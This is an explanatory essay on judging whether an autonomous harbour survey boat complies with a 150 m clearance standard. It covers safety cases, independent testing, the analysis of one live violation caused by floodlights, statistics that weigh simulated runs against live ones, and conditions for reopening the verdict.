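The survey boat can't have a net around it, and its monitor must stay on whenever people are nearby. Each time the monitor steps in, the boat logs the positions of everything around it, and the tester replays the encounter in the simulator from that moment with the monitor off to find out what the AI would have done. If the monitor stepped in 9 times during 300 live night encounters, and the AI came too close in 4 of the replays, the tester should include both numbers in the trial report, even if the boat itself never went within 150 m of anyone.

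## Deciding whether the system complies

After the trials, the harbour authority has to decide whether the survey boat may work in the approach. The evidence includes 3,000 simulated night runs without a violation and 40 live night runs. In one of the live runs, the boat passed a crewed fishing boat at 140 m, 10 m closer than allowed.

### The parts of a safety case

The usual way to get from test results to a decision is a safety case, in which the developer argues that the boat is safe enough for this use. For one part of the standard, it might contain the following:

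| Part | What it does | Survey boat example |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | States something that could turn out to be false | At night, this software version keeps the boat at least 150 m from crewed craft |
| Argument | Explains why the evidence supports the claim | The boat turns at an estimated 250 m, the turn uses up 40 m, and no estimate is more than 60 m too long |
| Evidence | Gives results that others can check | Logs of the simulated and live night runs |
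| Answered doubt | Deals with a reason to distrust the rest | Whether the simulator shows lights as the real cameras see them |

An assessor can't tell from logs alone why the boat kept clear, and so can't tell whether it would do so near a kind of light that the simulator lacks. A critic could undermine the argument by showing that one distance estimate was 70 m too long, even if no other craft came close that day.

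In *Guidance on the Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE)*, Hawkins, Alexander and colleagues (2026) structure a full safety case around the top claim that the system is sufficiently safe throughout its operational life. Two claims support it, one about operation inside the defined operating context and one about what happens outside it. For the first, the developer has to show that the craft's "safe operating concept", a specification of safe behaviour, deals with every hazardous scenario, and that the craft satisfies this specification.

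Engineers then break that concept down into requirements for the craft, its subsystems and their components. Each requirement needs its own claim, which the developer can support with test evidence, more detailed requirements at the next level down, or both. At every level, the developer must also show that any dangerous failures the design might introduce are under control.

Black squares in the diagrams mark the points where the developer must argue that part of the case, such as the list of hazardous scenarios, deserves confidence. Many of the templates in SACE concern these points, because a developer can deal with every hazard on a list that omits an important one.

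In SACE, Hawkins and colleagues assume that somebody has already defined "sufficiently safe". For the survey boat, that definition is the three-sentence standard.

### Fixed tests or an audited safety case

The authority could instead set a fixed test of, say, 50 encounters, and pass the boat only if it stays at least 150 m away in all of them. Two inspectors would reach the same result within days, and a small company would know in advance what it had to achieve. But the developer could tune the software to those 50 encounters, and the boat might still fail in encounters outside the test.

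The UN driving rules of 2026, which rely less on strict pass/fail criteria, mostly use the other approach. In a country that approves vehicles before sale, the authority's work has five parts:

1. It audits the manufacturer's safety management system, the processes by which the company finds risks, controls changes and learns from incidents.
2. It checks the credibility of the test environments. Sidley explains that the manufacturer's simulation has to be good enough, and its limits well enough understood, for others to rely on the results.
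3. It assesses the safety case, which must draw on simulation, track tests and road tests.
4. It may run its own confirmatory tests, including on a track or public roads.
5. After release, it receives prompt notice of critical events, short-term reports on serious ones and periodic reports on trends.

One argument for this approach is that no fixed list of tests can represent open roads. Gardner (2026), a lawyer at Shoosmiths, notes that under the rules no single validation method is sufficient. A fixed test also doesn't show how a company will handle the next fault. Waymo's cars could well have passed a school bus test in July 2025, the month before the software release that Waymo blamed for the violations in its recall. An audit of how Waymo checked new releases might have exposed the weakness.

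The main objection to this approach is that the result depends too much on who judges. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers in the US, complained that the draft rules didn't specify how many scenarios were enough, how long an assessment could take or how a company could appeal. It also argued that no country yet has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in such depth. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) summarises a UK paper from September that found that the new regulation sets some requirements without providing a way to assess them.

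Consumer Reports (2026), a US consumer group, worried instead that a safety case could become a document that nobody outside the company reviews, because US manufacturers certify their own vehicles. Consumer Reports and the carmakers both objected that the comparison with a competent and careful driver lacks objective criteria. The carmakers would rely on "absence of unreasonable risk" for now, but that is no easier to measure. Consumer Reports' proposal for independent assessment against enforceable standards is more convincing, although it requires the expert assessors that the carmakers say don't exist.

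Authorities can combine methods. The European Commission kept performance requirements and tests in its rules for fully automated vehicles, and added documentation from the manufacturer because the systems are so complex. According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's representative told the UN experts that the country's regulation would build on the draft UN text with more detailed provisions. International guidance on what evidence to provide is also being prepared, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026) gives March 2027 as the earliest date for its adoption.

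For the survey boat, the fixed conditions should determine whether a run is a violation, and the safety case should help determine what to do about it. The developer may argue that a pass at 140 m was harmless, but not that it met a 150 m limit.

### Who should decide

The developer knows the boat best and should write the safety case, but shouldn't choose the tests or decide whether the boat complies. The obvious reason is that the developer has money at stake. Another is that even an honest developer can't test for something that hasn't occurred to them. If the same engineers write the software and the simulator, a light they forgot in one will probably be missing from the other.

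The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) therefore requires a separate set of test data that developers never see. This set shares no examples with the development data, includes unfamiliar conditions and grows over time. The survey boat's tester could keep 200 encounters secret in the same way. If the boat fails one, the developer needs the details to fix the fault, so the tester must then replace that encounter. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a system learns from labelled examples. It excludes reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, until test procedures for it mature.

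People disagree about how independent a reviewer must be. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the draft UN rules required an independent review without specifying whether the reviewer had to come from outside the company. The Alliance wants the rules to accept review by a separate internal department, because outside experts may be scarce and would see trade secrets. Internal reviewers can catch mistakes, but their employer can overrule them. The harbour authority should therefore choose the tester, even if the developer pays, and should receive the raw logs at the same time as the developer.

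An independent judge also needs to know what the developer knows. After the two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, the FAA, which certifies aircraft in the US, proposed rules on how manufacturers should disclose safety-critical information to it. The survey boat's developer should likewise have to report violations found in its private tests, including those it believes it has fixed.

The harbour authority isn't entirely neutral either, because it wants the seabed mapped. It should publish the reasons for its decision so that the skippers and swimmers who bear the risk can challenge them.

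### Handling the violation

The tester has to confirm the 140 m pass before anyone argues about it. Each position logger could be wrong by 5 m, so the true distance could have been anywhere from 130 m to 150 m, and 150 m would just be legal. The tester checks both loggers against a surveyed mark on the jetty and finds each accurate to within 1 m. The true distance was therefore between 138 m and 142 m, and the run was a violation. The tester should also recheck the runs that narrowly complied, because rechecking only the failures can lower the number of violations but never raise it.

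The next step is to find the cause. According to the log, the survey boat started its turn at an estimated 250 m from the fishing boat, but the true distance was 180 m. The fishing boat's crew had been working under bright deck floodlights, close to a moored barge. The lights dazzled the camera, and the radar merged the fishing boat and the barge into one echo. The runtime monitor didn't step in because it took its distances from the same camera and radar.

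The tester adds floodlights and merged echoes to the simulator and replays the encounter. The simulated boat passes at 141 m with the floodlights on and at 209 m with them off, which is good evidence that the lights were a necessary part of the cause.

This step is easier because the survey boat logs its distance estimates. A growing number of cars use a single AI model for the whole task, from camera image to steering. GlobalAutoRegs reports that Japan has proposed that the UN group consider special provisions for these cars, partly because the root cause of an accident is hard to find. If the survey boat used a single model in this way, the tester could still replay the run with different lights but would have no distance estimate to compare with the true distance.

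The tester must also judge how severe the violation was and whether the boat could have avoided it. Severity should reflect what the same fault could do next time, even though this pass hurt nobody and 10 m made little difference to the fishing crew. If the error had been 200 m instead of 70 m, the survey boat would have been within 10 m of the fishing boat by the end of its turn. A competent skipper would easily have avoided the violation, since deck floodlights make a boat easier for a person to see.

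The authority can then respond in three ways, and may combine them:

| Response | When it is suitable |
|---|---|
| Fix and retest | The cause is known, and the new tests would reveal a failed fix |
| Narrow the envelope | The cause is limited to conditions that the boat can recognise and stay out of |
| Refuse | The cause is unknown, could occur anywhere, or keeps returning in new forms |

A fix needs tests beyond the run that failed. Waymo's school bus violations continued after its software update, and the one in January had a different cause. For the survey boat, the old software should fail in the corrected simulator and the new software should pass. If the old software passes too, the simulator still isn't reproducing the fault.

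### Why the simulated record doesn't outweigh one live run

The developer might add all the night runs together and report 1 violation in 3,040, a rate of 0.03%. In the live runs alone, the rate is 1 in 40, or 2.5%. So few runs can't fix the true rate precisely, but one violation in 40 is hard to reconcile with a rate below about 0.13% or above about 11%. If the live runs were typical of the 20,000 encounters the boat might have in a year, even 0.13% would mean about 26 violations. (They may not be typical, because the tester chose difficult encounters.)

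The two records also conflict. The 3,000 clean runs are consistent with a violation rate of up to about 0.1%. At that rate, the chance of seeing any violation in 40 runs would be only about 4%. So either the result was bad luck or the simulator leaves something out. The tester knows that it left out floodlights, so none of the 3,000 runs tested what the boat does when floodlights dazzle its camera.

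Another 100,000 clean runs in the same simulator would lower the combined figure to 0.001%, but the boat would still misjudge the next floodlit fishing boat. The simulated runs remain useful evidence about the encounters they represent, including the kayak in front of the jetty lights.

A single live failure shouldn't always count for this much. If the tester had found that the fishing boat's logger was faulty and the true distance was 165 m, there would have been no violation. But once the tester has confirmed a violation and found that the simulator couldn't have produced it, no number of simulated runs can outweigh it.

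### By day only, or not at all

The 10 m shortfall alone understates the case for a full refusal. The monitor failed along with the AI, and it relies on the same sensors, which is a weakness by day as well. This is also the second time lights have caused the boat to make an error. The developer's earlier fix dealt with a kayak's lamp but evidently not the wider problem, so the authority could reasonably ask for a better camera system before allowing any work.

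A refusal has drawbacks too. The harbour would have to keep using a crewed launch, which puts surveyors at risk, and the authority would gain no experience of the boat in service. Releasing the boat for daytime use avoids these drawbacks, but only if daylight removes the danger.

Suppose the boat has also completed 100 live day runs without a violation. That rules out only violation rates above about 3%, which isn't strong enough evidence by itself. It helps that the simulated and real distances agreed closely by day and that deck floodlights don't dazzle a camera in full daylight. But a low sun might, so limiting the boat to daylight would not rule out the cause of the violation. It would be better to allow the boat to work only when the sun is at least 10° above the horizon, which it can calculate from the time and its position.

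The EU has also considered lifting the limit on the number of fully automated vehicles, starting with those that park themselves, according to a draft amendment reproduced by Europalov, a Norwegian site about EU law. Even for these, the draft called for additional safety requirements and tests in selected scenarios.

The authority finds that the boat doesn't comply at night and bars it from working then. It allows the boat to work by day for six months, within the sun limit, once the boat's monitor has its own distance sensor and has passed tests in which the AI deliberately steers too close. An operator must watch the boat the whole time, rather than being on call, and be able to stop it at once. If the tester had not found the cause of the violation, the authority should have refused the boat entirely, because nobody would have known which conditions to exclude.

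Before the developer starts on the fix, the authority also sets the conditions for reconsidering night work. The new software must complete 300 live night runs without a violation, at least 50 of them near floodlit boats. The violation rate could still be as high as 1% after those runs. To support any stronger claim, the developer would need the corrected simulator and evidence that it now matches the real boat.

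### What reopens the verdict

The top claim in SACE covers the system's whole operational life, but Hawkins and colleagues limit their guidance to work before deployment. The operator therefore has to keep the safety case up to date, and the authority has to decide which changes require a new verdict.

Software updates are the most frequent reason to reopen a compliance decision. In October 2026 the Netherlands proposed that carmakers run an "AI management system" covering data, testing and changes to AI models. According to GlobalAutoRegs, this would avoid the need to re-approve model updates. Companies could then release safety fixes sooner, but a bad update could reach the whole fleet before any outsider had examined it. For the survey boat, the authority should agree a list of minor changes in advance. Any other change, such as retraining the vision system, should suspend the permission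 until the boat has passed new tests.

Conditions can change even if the software doesn't, and changes in people's behaviour are harder to notice than physical changes such as new lights on shore. Once local skippers learn that the survey boat always gives way, some will probably start cutting across its bow, and the encounters in the original tests will no longer be typical.

After any violation in service, work in the affected conditions should stop while the tester repeats the steps used for the 140 m pass. Reports also need context, and Consumer Reports wants them to show the miles driven, whether the vehicle was outside its permitted conditions, whether a system had failed and whether a remote assistant was involved. For the survey boat, reports should give the number of encounters instead of miles, because three close passes in 100 encounters are much more worrying than three in 10,000.

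Near misses can give a warning before anyone is hurt. GlobalAutoRegs describes a European Commission paper that tested possible warning measures on driving records with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. The better of the two measures reported, distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883 at telling crashes from normal driving. This means it would rank a randomly chosen crash as more dangerous than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. This result doesn't show that a fleet with many short gaps will have more crashes later. The survey boat's operator should still report every pass between 150 m and 170 m, and the authority should review the verdict if these become more common.

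TRL, a British transport research organisation, proposes that manufacturers also monitor whether the arguments in their safety cases still hold. The survey boat's case depends on the boat never overestimating a distance by more than 60 m. Many larger boats broadcast their positions, so the survey boat can check its estimates against those broadcasts on every trip. If it overestimates a distance by 65 m, the authority should reopen the verdict, even if the other boat was half a kilometre away.
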